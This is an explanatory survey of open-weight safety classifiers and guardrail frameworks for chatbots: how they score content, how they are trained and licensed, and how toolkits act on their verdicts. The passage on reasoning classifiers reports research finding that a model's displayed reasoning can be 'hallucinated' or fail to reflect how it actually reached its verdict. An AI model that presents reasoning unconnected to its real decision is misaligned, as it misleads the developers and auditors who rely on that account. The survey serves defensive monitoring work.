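# Open-weight safety classifiers and open-source governance frameworks for large language models

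## What are open safety classifiers and governance frameworks?

A safety classifier is a model that checks whether the inputs or outputs of another AI system, usually a chatbot, break a stated rule. The rule might forbid instructions for building a bomb or, on a children's site, any sexual content. Since 2023, companies, institutes and non-profits have released many such classifiers for anyone to download and run. Developers have also published governance frameworks, which are software that turns written rules into checks, actions, tests and records around an AI system. People use "open" loosely for both, and much of the argument about them depends on exactly what the developer has released.

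### Safety inside the model and around it

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, write text by repeatedly predicting the next word from the words so far, as Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains for Llama, the company's family of downloadable models. The predictions depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them, adjusted during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines and change its behaviour with further training, called fine-tuning.

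Model makers usually try to make a model safer by training it to decline dangerous requests. This behaviour is spread through the same weights that do everything else, so developers can't replace it separately, and adding a rule means more training. A developer can also run a safety classifier alongside the main model as a separate check. The classifier has its own weights and rules, so the developer can quickly tighten it, replace it or switch it off without changing the main model. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), which announced two downloadable classifiers, says the company uses both methods because the second layer may catch what the first let through, a principle known as defence in depth.

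People who build on downloaded models don't get that second layer by default. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025), the proceedings of a San Francisco meeting of about 45 researchers and practitioners, points out that most closed models come with some filtering built in. Customers reach those models through an API, a connection to the maker's servers, where the maker can filter the traffic. Someone running an open model has to find and install a filter.

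### Where the checks sit

An input filter checks what a user sends to the model. An output filter checks the model's response before the user sees it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) includes an example that shows the difference. A user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and the assistant suggests stealing one from the zoo. An input filter would rightly let the question through because it is harmless, and would not check the answer, which is criminal planning.

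Filtering inputs and filtering outputs each have drawbacks. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, which describes a 2025 classifier, notes that an input filter can stop a harmful prompt before the main model responds, while an output filter gives the model a chance to answer it well. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced violations more than output filtering did, but it also increased refusals more. Developers can use both, but this adds delay and takes more memory, which matters on a phone. François and colleagues add that the stock refusal a user sees when a filter is triggered can itself do harm in some high-risk situations. A message such as "I can't help you with this" may not make someone in a crisis safer.

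An AI agent carries out tasks such as booking travel, editing files or sending messages through a series of tool calls. Its trajectory is the full sequence of those steps and their results. A check on an agent may need to judge the whole trajectory, because steps that look harmless individually can be harmful together.

Developers also use classifiers offline, outside live conversations, to remove private or illegal material from training data, to find hostile prompts in old logs and build test sets from them, and to search a model's past answers for problems. Speed hardly matters for these tasks. François and colleagues suggest that a developer might run a one-billion-parameter classifier in the live product and a 27-billion-parameter one on the logs.

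### Counting the mistakes

A safety classifier's verdict is right or wrong only relative to a rule. Many classifiers learn a harm taxonomy, a fixed list of categories of unsafe content, during training. Others read a written policy in plain language each time they judge content. In both cases, somebody has to decide what counts as a violation within each category. Under the guidelines that Inan and colleagues wrote, when a person hints at self-harm, any reply that fails to link to health resources is a violation, "even if entirely supportive". Another company could reasonably allow such a reply, and under its rules a classifier that flagged the reply would be wrong.

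To measure a classifier's mistakes under their own rule, developers need a golden set, which is a set of examples that people have carefully labelled. Suppose the set has 100 messages, 20 of which break the rule. The classifier gives each message a score between 0 and 1 and flags those that score above a chosen threshold. The numbers below are invented.

| Threshold | Violations caught | Violations missed | Acceptable, flagged | Acceptable, passed | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
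|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18 | 2 | 20 | 60 | 90% | 25% | 47% | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 72 | 70% | 10% | 64% | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 11 | 2 | 78 | 45% | 2.5% | 82% | 0.58 |

In the middle row, the classifier catches 14 of the 20 violations, so its recall is 70%. Its false negative rate, the share of violations it misses, is 30%. It wrongly flags 8 of the 80 acceptable messages, a false positive rate of 10%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that break the rule, is 14 out of 22, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R). It is 0.67 here and drops sharply if either precision or recall is poor.

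Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches four more violations but also flags twelve more harmless messages. Raising it to 0.8 nearly eliminates false alarms but misses more than half the violations. All three rows use the same classifier. F1 is highest in the middle row, but it doesn't measure how much harm each kind of mistake does. A threshold of 0.3 would probably suit a service for people in distress, while 0.8 would suit a tool for crime novelists.

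These figures are fairly close to real ones. Meta reports that in its in-house tests on English text, Llama Guard 4 had a recall of 69%, a false positive rate of 11% and an F1 of 61% when used as an output filter.

Precision depends on how common violations are. In the invented set, one message in five broke the rule, but the share may be much lower on a live service. If it were one in a hundred, the middle-row classifier would catch 70 of the 100 violations in 10,000 messages and wrongly flag 990 of the 9,900 acceptable ones. Precision would fall from 64% to about 7%, even with the same classifier and threshold. A precision or F1 figure from a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to a particular product unless one knows how common violations are in each.

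Classifiers can be arranged in a cascade, in which a fast one screens everything and a slower one reviews what the first flagged. The first can have a low threshold because the second will clear many of the false alarms. OpenAI uses this approach for biology and self-harm. Small classifiers with high recall pick out the relevant content, and a slower model reviews it by reasoning about the policy.

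To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers plot precision against recall at every threshold and report the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect. This requires a score, not just a yes or no. Inan and colleagues could not compute the area for GPT-4 or Microsoft's moderation service because neither returned a probability. A score is more useful when it is well calibrated, meaning that it matches the true frequency of violations. For example, about 80% of messages that score 0.8 should break the rule.

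### What exactly is open

At least four things can independently be open or closed: the model's weights, the code that trained and runs it, the training data, and the written policy. An open-weight model is one whose weights people can download and run, whether or not the rest is public. Open-source is a stronger claim. For software, it means that anyone may inspect, change and reuse the code under an open licence. For AI, the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the best-known definition of the term, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require the data itself, since some data cannot lawfully be shared, but the maker must fully describe even the data it cannot share.

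By this measure, most of the well-known classifiers are only open-weight. In their survey of filters, François and colleagues list the openness of Meta's Llama Guard 3 as "weights". Meta derived Llama Guard 4 from a model in its Llama 4 family, for which the OSAI Index, a public index that grades models layer by layer, lists some code for running the model but no datasheet, the usual description of training data. The policy layer is easy to forget. When a classifier learns its rule from labelled examples, the rule exists only as a pattern in the weights, and an outsider who has the weights may still not know what instructions the labellers followed. With a classifier that reads a written policy, the user supplies the policy and can publish it or keep it private.

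The licence determines what people may do with what they have downloaded. Apache 2.0 is a permissive software licence from 2004. Under its terms, set out in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0*, each contributor grants everyone a perpetual and irrevocable right to use, change and pass on the work free of charge, along with a licence to any of the contributor's patents that the work needs. Anyone who passes it on must include the licence text, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. A user who sues over patents in the work loses the patent licence. The licence allows use for any purpose and provides no warranty.

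Meta releases Llama Guard 4 under the Llama 4 Community License, which it calls "a bespoke commercial license". Anyone who wants to download the weights from the model-sharing site Hugging Face must first give their full legal name, date of birth and organisation. A company with more than 700 million monthly users must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. Products must display "Built with Llama", and anyone who uses the classifier's verdicts to train and distribute a new model must begin its name with "Llama". If a user breaches the terms, Meta can end the agreement, and the user must then delete the model.

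Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* also prohibits certain uses, including military work and the operation of critical infrastructure. It withholds the rights to Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from companies based in the European Union. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, so on a plain reading a company based in Paris may not build with it, although people in the EU may use a finished product that contains it. These limits make more sense for a model that generates text than for one that only classifies it. For example, the policy could bar an electricity company from using Llama Guard 4 to screen an assistant in its control room.

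Such terms fail the Open Source Initiative's first requirement, the freedom to use the system for any purpose without asking permission. Releasing the weights under an Apache licence doesn't meet every requirement either if the training code and a description of the training data are missing. People also use "open source" more loosely than this definition allows. OpenAI calls its classifiers open-weight, but in the same announcement it quotes a partner who calls them open source.

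### A short history

The first safety classifiers moderated what people wrote to one another. Google's Perspective API, which dates from 2017, scored comments for traits such as toxicity, insults and threats. Its early versions rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Muslim" or "gay", because those words often appeared in abuse in the training data. OpenAI later offered a moderation service with categories such as hate, violence and self-harm. Inan and colleagues, working at Meta, found these services a poor fit for chatbots because they did not distinguish the user's words from the chatbot's, enforced one fixed policy each, ran on small models, and were available only through an API, so outsiders could not fine-tune them. In December 2023 the Meta team released the weights of Llama Guard, a language model with seven billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to answer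 "safe" or "unsafe" and name the category. They trained it on three quarters of a set of 13,997 labelled prompts and responses. On OpenAI's moderation test, Llama Guard scored 0.847 for the area under the precision-recall curve, against 0.856 for OpenAI's service. Kim (2026), in *Defensive M2S*, credits Llama Guard with pioneering the approach and lists some later classifiers: NVIDIA's Nemotron Safety Guard, which has 13 risk categories and a label for content that needs caution; WildGuard, which also detects whether a model has refused; and ShieldGemma.

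Most of these classifiers were trained on a particular taxonomy, but a classifier can also take its rules from the user. Before 2025, Llama Guard already accepted a different list of categories in its prompt, and with a few examples added it beat OpenAI's service on OpenAI's own test. In October 2025, OpenAI went further and released two models, of 20 and 120 billion parameters, designed to reason through a written policy before giving a verdict. A gaming forum, for instance, could write its own rule about posts that discuss cheating. In August 2026, the French company Mistral applied the idea in a smaller model of three billion parameters. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes a classifier that takes the policy as a yes-or-no question about a text or an image, returns a score that the developer can threshold, and runs on a single graphics processor with 16 gigabytes of memory.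 Both companies released their models under the Apache 2.0 licence.

### What a framework does that a classifier cannot

All of these models produce only a verdict. OpenAI says developers decide "how, if at all" to use its classifiers' conclusions. A governance framework is software for acting on verdicts and managing the policy behind them. This includes blocking a message or sending it to a human reviewer, applying different rules to children and adults, recording who decided what under which version of the policy, and rerunning the tests when that policy changes. A framework may call one or more classifiers, as well as simpler checks such as a spending limit on an agent. Its quality is separate from that of the classifiers. An accurate verdict is of little use if nothing acts on it, and a framework that reliably enforces bad verdicts will block the wrong people.

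## How does an open safety classifier reach its verdict?

Most open safety classifiers are language models that developers have retrained to judge text rather than continue it. They use the same computation as other language models. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One run through the network, called a forward pass, gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, that reflects how likely the token is to come next. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. If the input ends with a question that has a one-word answer, such as "safe" or "unsafe", the probabilities of those words give a verdict before the model writes anything. Designs differ in what the input includes besides the content being judged, how much the model writes before it answers, and whether it waits for the whole text.

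### Fixed categories: Llama Guard and its successors

The input to Llama Guard has four parts: a numbered list of categories that describes what each forbids and allows, an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's, the conversation, and the answer format. To switch from input filter to output filter, a developer only has to reword the instruction. The 2023 version had six categories: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, self-harm, and criminal planning. The first token of the answer is "safe" or "unsafe", and any category codes follow on a second line. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, which describes a later version, explains that the probability of the first token serves as the "unsafe" score. A developer who doesn't need the categories can apply a threshold to that score and skip the rest of the answer.

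For training data, Inan and colleagues took the opening prompts from conversations that Anthropic had collected for research on harmlessness. They discarded the original replies and had one of Meta's models write new ones, some complying and some refusing. Meta's red team, specialists in attacking the company's models, then labelled each prompt and reply. The resulting dataset had 3,915 prompts about criminal planning but only 89 about self-harm. Because the researchers kept a quarter of the data for testing, the classifier learned to judge self-harm from fewer than 70 prompts and about as many replies.

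If Llama Guard had been trained on the same six categories every time, it could have memorised them and ignored the list in its prompt. The team therefore deleted categories at random during training. In some examples they deleted only categories that the example didn't violate, and the label stayed the same. In others they deleted every violated category and changed the label to "safe". The advice to steal a tiger from the zoo, for instance, would become "safe" once criminal planning was off the list. This trained the model to classify text using only the categories in its prompt, which helps explain why Llama Guard can work with a different list even though it was trained on one set of definitions.

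Llama Guard 4 sorts unsafe content into 14 categories. Thirteen follow a standard list from MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the last covers abuse of tools that run code. When a user asks how to make a bomb, the classifier returns "unsafe" and "S9", the code for indiscriminate weapons, but doesn't explain why that category applies. Meta built the classifier from Llama 4 Scout, a larger model in which some layers have one block that processes every token and sixteen others, one of which is selected for each token. Meta removed the sixteen, kept the shared block, and fine-tuned the remaining 12 billion parameters on data from two earlier Llama Guards, along with new multilingual and multi-image examples. Meta warns that judging defamation, intellectual property or election claims may require up-to-date factual knowledge, which a classifier working from its weights alone may not have.

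Other developers have changed the form of the answer. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, which has a middle verdict, "controversial", for content that one product might block and another allow. This verdict counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents HaloGuard, a classifier from the company Astroware AI that judges only users' prompts and comes in versions with 0.8 and 4 billion parameters. It answers with one or more of 75 labels, each of which combines a verdict with a category.

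### Reasoning from a written policy: gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy and the content to be judged, and writes out how the policy applies to the content before giving its conclusion. A developer can therefore change a rule by editing a sentence of the policy. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier is not given the policy behind its training labels, so changing a rule means retraining it. The larger model's Hugging Face page, *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, says that developers can set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high, and that the raw reasoning is for developers and safety staff, not general users.

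OpenAI's account of the training describes Safety Reasoner, an internal tool whose approach the open models implement. The company gave a model policy-labelling tasks and rewarded it when its judgements matched the correct judgements of human experts. This is reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. On this account, a chain of reasoning that ended in the expert's label would earn the reward whether or not it described how the model had reached that label.

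OpenAI found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it recommends considering one for more complex risks. Such a classifier probably does better because examples can convey distinctions that the written policy leaves out. Reasoning is also slow, since the model produces its tokens one after another. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) tries to avoid the delay by training a classifier on written rationales and then compressing them into internal steps, so that it writes none when in use. This saves time but leaves developers no rationales to read.

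Reasoning can also make scores less useful. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) found that a reasoning classifier's scores clustered near 0 and 1, which leaves little room to adjust a threshold. At thresholds that allowed a 1% false positive rate, the reasoning classifier caught 10% of violations, while a smaller one without reasoning caught 45%. The paper did not test gpt-oss-safeguard.

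A model can also read a policy without writing any reasoning. ROOST, an organisation that shares open tools for online safety, describes one such classifier, CoPE-B-A4B, from the company Zentropi. It takes a long policy along with the content and, after one forward pass, returns a single token that amounts to yes or no. It has 25 billion parameters but uses about 4 billion of them for each token. In ROOST's tests, each call took well under a second on ordinary graphics processors, even with a long policy.

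### A score from one token: Shieldstral

Mistral's Shieldstral also answers in one pass. Its technical report, *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026), describes an input with three fields. The instruction sets the context and strictness, and can include a definition of unsafe content. The query is a yes-or-no question, such as whether the content promotes physical violence. The document is the content itself, which can be a prompt, a response, both, or an image with or without text.

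After the forward pass, the software reads only the logits for "yes" and "no", written z_yes and z_no, and converts them into a score:

score = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

Suppose z_yes is 1.2 and z_no is −0.8. Then e^1.2 is about 3.32 and e^−0.8 is about 0.45, so the score is 3.32 / 3.77, or 0.88. A developer using a threshold of 0.5, as Mistral does in its tests, would flag the content, while one using 0.9 would let it pass.

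Dividing the top and bottom by e^(z_yes) gives 1 / (1 + e^−(z_yes − z_no)), so the score depends only on the gap between the two logits. A gap of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a gap of 2, as here, gives 0.88, and a gap of about 2.2 gives 0.9.

The formula would give a definite score even if the model gave both words very low probabilities, as it might after a garbled question. Training reduces this risk because it rewards the model for putting its probability on the right answer out of the whole vocabulary. The formula doesn't ensure good calibration, so developers need to check calibration on their own golden set.

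The meaning of a score also depends on how the question is worded. Mistral trained Shieldstral partly on inverted questions, such as whether an image is safe from violence, for which a high score means the content is acceptable. The score covers only what the developer asked. A text about kidnapping can correctly get a low score on a question about physical violence, so a product with several rules needs several questions or one broad one.

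Mistral trained Shieldstral from Ministral 3B, a language model that also accepts images, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. It trained one version on public datasets and another on both public and synthetic data, then blended the weights of both versions with those of a general instruction-following model. The version with synthetic data was much better at telling similar policies apart but slightly worse on a standard safety test, and the blend recovered most of that loss.

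### Checking text while the model writes it: Qwen3Guard

Chatbots usually show their answers as they write them, so an output filter that needs the finished response must either keep the user waiting or act after the user has read most of it. Rechecking the text at intervals takes a lot of computation, because an ordinary classifier starts from the beginning each time. Checking a 320-token response every 32 tokens means processing 32 + 64 + … + 320, or 1,760 tokens, and the total grows roughly with the square of the length.

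The streaming version of Qwen3Guard processes each token once. The Qwen Team attached two small classification layers, or heads, to the end of a Qwen3 language model. At each token, the model produces a hidden state, a list of numbers that encodes the text so far. One head reads the hidden state at the end of the user's message and judges the prompt, while the other reads it at every token of the response. Each head gives probabilities for safe, controversial and unsafe, and for the harm categories. In the team's tests, the system flagged a response only when it classified two tokens in a row as controversial or unsafe, so that a single misclassified token would not stop a harmless answer.

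Training the response head requires a label for every token, but datasets usually label only whole responses. To find where the harm began in each harmful response, the team cut it off after each token in turn and had several language models continue it. The ordinary version of Qwen3Guard then judged the completed texts. If it rated at least 85% of them unsafe or controversial, that token was a candidate for the boundary. This test alone would often place the boundary too early, because models can continue a harmless opening in harmful ways. A much larger Qwen model therefore also judged the text up to that token, without guessing what came next. The first token that failed both tests, and every token after it, took the response's label. As a result, the training data contained no examples in which a later disclaimer made a harmful response safe again.

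The classifier that judges a response before it is finished scored about two F1 points lower on average than the version that reads the finished text. Human annotators agreed on the first harmful sentence in 813 responses, and the classifier's first flagged token fell in that sentence about 86% of the time. The team excluded responses on which the annotators disagreed, so the classifier would probably do worse on less clear-cut text. The classifier was slower on responses that included a model's own reasoning, detecting the harm within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases.

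*SentGuard* (2026) checks the response at the end of each sentence, which takes fewer classifier calls than checking every token but can still stop a response partway. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) checks every token but aims to forecast harm by giving each partial response a risk score, instead of looking for the point where harm begins.

### Small encoders and distilled models

Llama Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard, Shieldstral and Qwen3Guard are all decoders. Each token in a decoder can draw only on the tokens before it, which suits generating text. In an encoder, every token can draw on the whole text, and a head turns the encoder's summary of that text directly into labels. Na built LeanGuard from a 395-million-parameter encoder and three heads, which predict whether the request is harmful, whether the response is harmful, and whether the assistant refused. Na estimates that LeanGuard needs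 about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning classifier with 1.24 billion parameters.

An encoder's classification heads usually limit it to a fixed set of categories. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) avoids this by giving the encoder the candidate labels along with the text, so that it can score labels that weren't in its training data. Its taxonomy has 996 labels on three levels. Some cover benign content, such as defensive cybersecurity and general medical information, so that the model can learn to recognise a sensitive topic without treating it as a violation. Median latency was below 30 milliseconds for inputs of 1,024 tokens, and below 10 milliseconds on the smallest model. However, a short label can't set out exceptions as a written policy can.

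Another way to make a small classifier is distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) used Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher to sort about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets into seven categories. The students ranged from simple word-based models to small language models. The encoder among them takes about 24 milliseconds per request on an ordinary processor (CPU), compared with seconds for current open classifiers with a billion or more parameters.

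The students compute a separate logit z for each category and convert it to a score, 1 / (1 + e^−z). Shieldstral uses the same formula, with the gap between "yes" and "no" in place of z. The scores don't have to add up to 1, so a prompt can fall into several categories at once, and a developer can change the threshold for self-harm without affecting the one for fraud.

A student model can also learn its teacher's mistakes. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose Llama Guard 3 as the teacher because it performed best of the candidates they tried, but its F1 averaged only 0.52 across the categories. They corrected one obvious kind of error by rejecting "safe" labels for prompts from datasets that contain only harmful ones. They also separated the 75,112 training prompts whose licences allow commercial use from the 22,332 whose terms restrict it, so that a company can train on the first group alone.

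### How developers make the training data

Public safety datasets often use different standards for what is unsafe. The Qwen Team found that WildGuard's verdicts fit the labels in one public dataset, Aegis, but were much too strict for OpenAI's moderation set. A model trained on both, without any indication of which standard applies, learns from contradictory labels.

The Qwen Team used borderline cases to create its "controversial" label. It split its training data in half and trained a stricter and a more permissive model on each half by varying the mix of safe and unsafe examples. Each pair then classified the other half, and the team labeled examples "controversial" when the two models disagreed. The report is inconsistent about which mix produced which model. It first states that extra safe examples make a model more permissive, then describes the model trained on extra safe examples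 as the strict one. Either way, the label marks content near the boundary between safe and unsafe for Qwen's own models, which may differ from content that people disagree about.

Mistral converted every dataset into the same yes-or-no format but set a different level of strictness in each one's instruction. The classifier is told to flag borderline content in data on attacks that try to trick a model into breaking its rules, but only clear harm in data about the quality of responses. Two datasets can then label similar content differently without contradicting each other. The team also had a language model check the public labels and dropped examples where its label differed from the dataset's. This would remove many errors, but probably also some difficult cases that the human annotators had labeled correctly.

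The resulting training set has about 54.1 million examples, of which 45.2 million are public text, 4.5 million involve images and 4.4 million are synthetic text. The synthetic text teaches Shieldstral to tell similar policies apart. A language model receives a harmless text and two neighbouring categories, rewrites the text so that it violates one but not the other, and writes a question about each. In one of Calvi and colleagues' examples, the rewrite encourages someone to set a building on fire while people sleep inside. The right answer is "yes" to a question about physical violence and "no" to a question about the neighbouring category. Because the text is the same for both questions, Shieldstral has to use the question to get both answers right.

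The team tested the effect of the training data on a separate set of categories. After training on public data alone, the model caught 46% of violations, with 91% precision. Adding the synthetic text raised recall to 95% but lowered precision to 76%. The final blend reached 86% recall and 92% precision. The same language models generated both this test set and the synthetic training text, so some of the gain may come from the classifier having learned their style. The team used different language models for its main test of new policies.

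A language model generates HaloGuard's training examples from written principles. Anthropic had earlier generated training data for its own classifiers from a "constitution", a document that sets out what is and isn't allowed, but it did not release the classifiers' weights. Astroware wrote 46 such documents and divided them into 2,940 narrow subcategories. Each harmful subcategory lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to mistake for harm. The entry for arson, for example, includes the word "accelerant" and names fire investigation as a legitimate use. The model writes a harmful prompt and a harmless twin on the same topic, with similar vocabulary but a different intent. It imitates the style of real prompts, because synthetic ones tend to be too tidy.

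Of the 1.26 million examples, 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful subcategory, and 17% are ordinary harmless requests. Astroware included both harmful and harmless examples in each of the 46 languages so that the classifier would not learn to treat a language as a sign of danger. The constitution's principles shape HaloGuard's weights before release, so users can't give it a new constitution as they can give gpt-oss-safeguard a new policy.

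These datasets all rely on language models to write, label or check examples. Na found that corrupting 30% of the labels at random lowered an encoder's F1 only from 83.0 to 80.6. But a teacher model's mistakes are not random, and if it consistently misses a certain kind of threat, every student model may miss it too.

### What each design costs

Developers measured these speeds on different hardware and with inputs of different lengths, so the table gives only a rough comparison.

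| Design | Speed | Flexibility | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed taxonomy (Llama Guard 4) | A few tokens from a 12-billion-parameter model | The user can change the category list, but large changes may need further training | Verdict and category codes |
| Reasoning over a policy (gpt-oss-safeguard) | Slow, often hundreds of tokens per verdict | The user edits the policy | Verdict and written reasoning |
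| One-token score (Shieldstral) | One forward pass of a 3-billion-parameter model | The user edits the question or instruction | Score only |
| Streaming (Qwen3Guard) | One step for each token of the response | Fixed categories, with a strict or loose setting | Severity, category and the point at which harm began |
| Small encoder or distilled model (LeanGuard, Opir) | Often tens of milliseconds, in some cases on a CPU | Usually fixed; Opir accepts new labels | Scores or labels for each task or category |

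### Can the displayed reasoning be trusted?

Only the reasoning classifier gives reasons for its verdict, which a developer might want to show to an auditor or use to settle an appeal. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) cautions that a model's reasoning can look plausible without reflecting the real basis of its decision, and that developers of reasoning classifiers generally haven't tested for this. *ConsisGuard* (2026) adds that most evaluations check only whether the verdict is right, not whether the reasoning applies the policy correctly or whether the verdict follows from that reasoning.

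Na tested whether the reasoning made any difference. Na trained two classifiers on the same base model and examples, one to reason before its verdict and the other to give only the verdict. Their F1 scores were almost identical, at 81.4. Na then had a reasoning classifier regenerate its reasoning several times for each input, and the majority verdict changed for only about 5% of inputs. In a similar experiment, *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) found that 2.5% of verdicts on text changed. Na also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the verdict from the model's hidden state. The probe was as confident near the start of the reasoning as at the end. Na concludes that the verdict was largely determined before the model wrote the reasoning.

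Agreement between repeated attempts is weak evidence on its own, because a model that did reason its way to a verdict should also reach the same one each time. The probe is stronger evidence, but it shows only that the verdict was detectable early on, not that the later text had no effect. Na also tested fairly small models, with 1.24 and 3 billion parameters, on short tasks that rarely need several steps, and expects reasoning to help more with complicated policies. Mistral's tests on unfamiliar policies provide a hint of this, as the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard beat Shieldstral by about three F1 points. However, gpt-oss-safeguard is also nearly seven times larger and had a separate policy prompt for each category.

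A classifier's written reasoning may not accurately describe how it reached a verdict, even if reasoning makes its verdicts more accurate. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) lists "hallucinated chains of thought" among the safety challenges observed. Developers shouldn't assume that the displayed reasoning determined the verdict, but it can still help them find mistakes, such as a rule that isn't in the policy or a clause the model misread. To check whether a clause mattered, they can change it and run the classifier again. For example, if the model's reasoning cites an exception for news reporting as grounds for allowing a post, and the post still passes after the developer deletes that exception, the verdict probably didn't depend on it.

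## What do open-source governance frameworks add to the classifier?

A classifier's verdict has no effect until other software acts on it. Osprey, a rules engine for online platforms, separates rules from the actions they trigger. According to its documentation, ROOST's *Osprey Rules*, rules by themselves "only create variables". Staff can search for posts that matched a rule, but Osprey won't remove a post or ban an account until a developer adds a WhenRules() statement that ties the rule to an effect. Governance frameworks supply such effects, along with the related review, records and tests.

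### One rule, from clause to record

Suppose a shop's policy for its customer-service chatbot includes "do not reveal a customer's personal data". Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* shows how a developer could enforce a similar rule. NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from the chipmaker NVIDIA that the software company Red Hat includes in its OpenShift AI platform.

The developer turns the clause into a configuration file. One line switches on a check named "detect sensitive data on output", and a short list specifies what to look for, such as people's names, email addresses and phone numbers. The toolkit then runs each reply through Presidio, a detector for personal information, before the customer sees it. In Red Hat's example, running the same detector on an incoming message that contains an email address returns the status "blocked" and the name of the check responsible.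 The developer can instead mask the address and let the rest of the text through.

The detector's list already differs from the rule it is meant to enforce. It covers anyone's name, so Red Hat's example blocks "My name is John Smith", and a bookshop's chatbot might be unable to say who wrote a novel. The list leaves out order histories and medical details, which the clause surely covers. The detector also has no information about who is asking, so it would stop customers from getting their own phone number. Another check in the same documentation blocks any message containing the word "password". It stops "Here is my password for the system", as intended, but would also stop "I forgot my password", which a help desk probably hears every day.

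A language model could apply the clause more directly. In another of Red Hat's examples, a model receives a moderation policy under which replies should "NOT contain any harmful, sensitive, or personal information", and outputs yes or no to indicate whether the software should block the reply. The model can be the chatbot's own or a separate one. The check adds a model call for every reply, and Red Hat warns that the results depend on how well the model follows the prompt.

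Some blocked replies will be false alarms, so a person should look at the doubtful ones. A review console such as ROOST's Coop can put them in a queue for privacy specialists and require each reviewer to select a policy reason before acting.

Finally, NeMo Guardrails can trace each request, with a separate entry for each check and model call and the time it took. The trace can include the text itself, but Red Hat advises turning this off in production to keep sensitive data out of the logs. The shop's record would then show that the privacy check ran on a particular reply, but would not include the reply's text.

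### Runtime toolkits

NeMo Guardrails sits between an application and its language model. NVIDIA lists five places for checks, which it calls rails: the user's input, the dialogue, retrieved documents, tool inputs and outputs, and the model's final output. Dialogue rails steer the conversation along paths that developers write in a small language called Colang.

One of Red Hat's examples limits the length of messages. A Python function counts the words and returns different results for messages over 80 words and over 100. A few lines of Colang then determine how the chatbot responds to each result. It comments on the length and continues if the message is over 80 words, but asks for a shorter message and stops if it is over 100. A developer could replace the word count with a classifier's score and keep the Colang much the same.

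The toolkit turns a classifier's verdicts into actions, so a bug in it can cause the wrong action even when the verdict is accurate. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 0.24.0 describe fixes for two such bugs. The toolkit could treat a safety model's answer as a successful check after failing to parse it, and it could return a pass when the requested type of check could not run, so a log of results would have recorded a pass in both cases. Checks can now return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform the text, instead of a true-or-false value or number that the toolkit had to interpret. The next release, 0.24.1, fixed the parsing of answers from Nemotron 3.5, one of NVIDIA's own models, so changing the classifier may also require changing the framework.

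Developers also have to choose what happens when a check breaks. A system can fail closed, withholding the reply, or fail open, sending it unchecked. If it fails closed, a classifier outage stops the chatbot from replying. Since version 0.24.0, NeMo Guardrails has failed closed when an output check breaks while the model is streaming its reply. The toolkit's original paper, *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023), advises thorough testing before production, and NVIDIA still cautions that the built-in checks "may or may not be suitable for a given production use case".

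*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes a similar platform combined with its own classifier. Each request can carry its own policy, which lists the categories to check and sets a threshold. A bank could focus on data leaks and fraudulent advice while a creative-writing site turned off the filter for political content, and both could use the same running model. The software calculates a score from the classifier's first token, in the same way as Shieldstral, and compares it with the threshold.

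The paper suggests thresholds of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, which it labels low, medium and high. A high threshold flags the least content, but elsewhere the paper uses "higher sensitivity" to mean flagging more. An administrator who picks "high" for a bank could get the most lenient setting, and should test it on a few known examples first. When settings vary by request, a log entry that reads "safe" means little unless the log also records the categories and threshold that applied.

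Wang and Li report that 95% of requests finish within 274.6 milliseconds. They don't state the hardware, the load or the length of the texts, so the figure is hard to compare with others. Much of the speed comes from quantisation, which stores each of the model's weights in fewer bits. They describe this as shrinking the model from 14 billion to 3.3 billion parameters, but quantisation doesn't remove parameters. The smaller number probably reflects memory use, since they also report a 4.2-fold saving in memory.

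OpenGuardrails finds and masks personal data with a separate, lighter tool, so the shop's rule depends less on the classifier than one might expect. Wang and Li acknowledge that targeted attacks may still fool the classifier and that it needs further fine-tuning for different countries, which their company sells as a service.

### Moderation infrastructure

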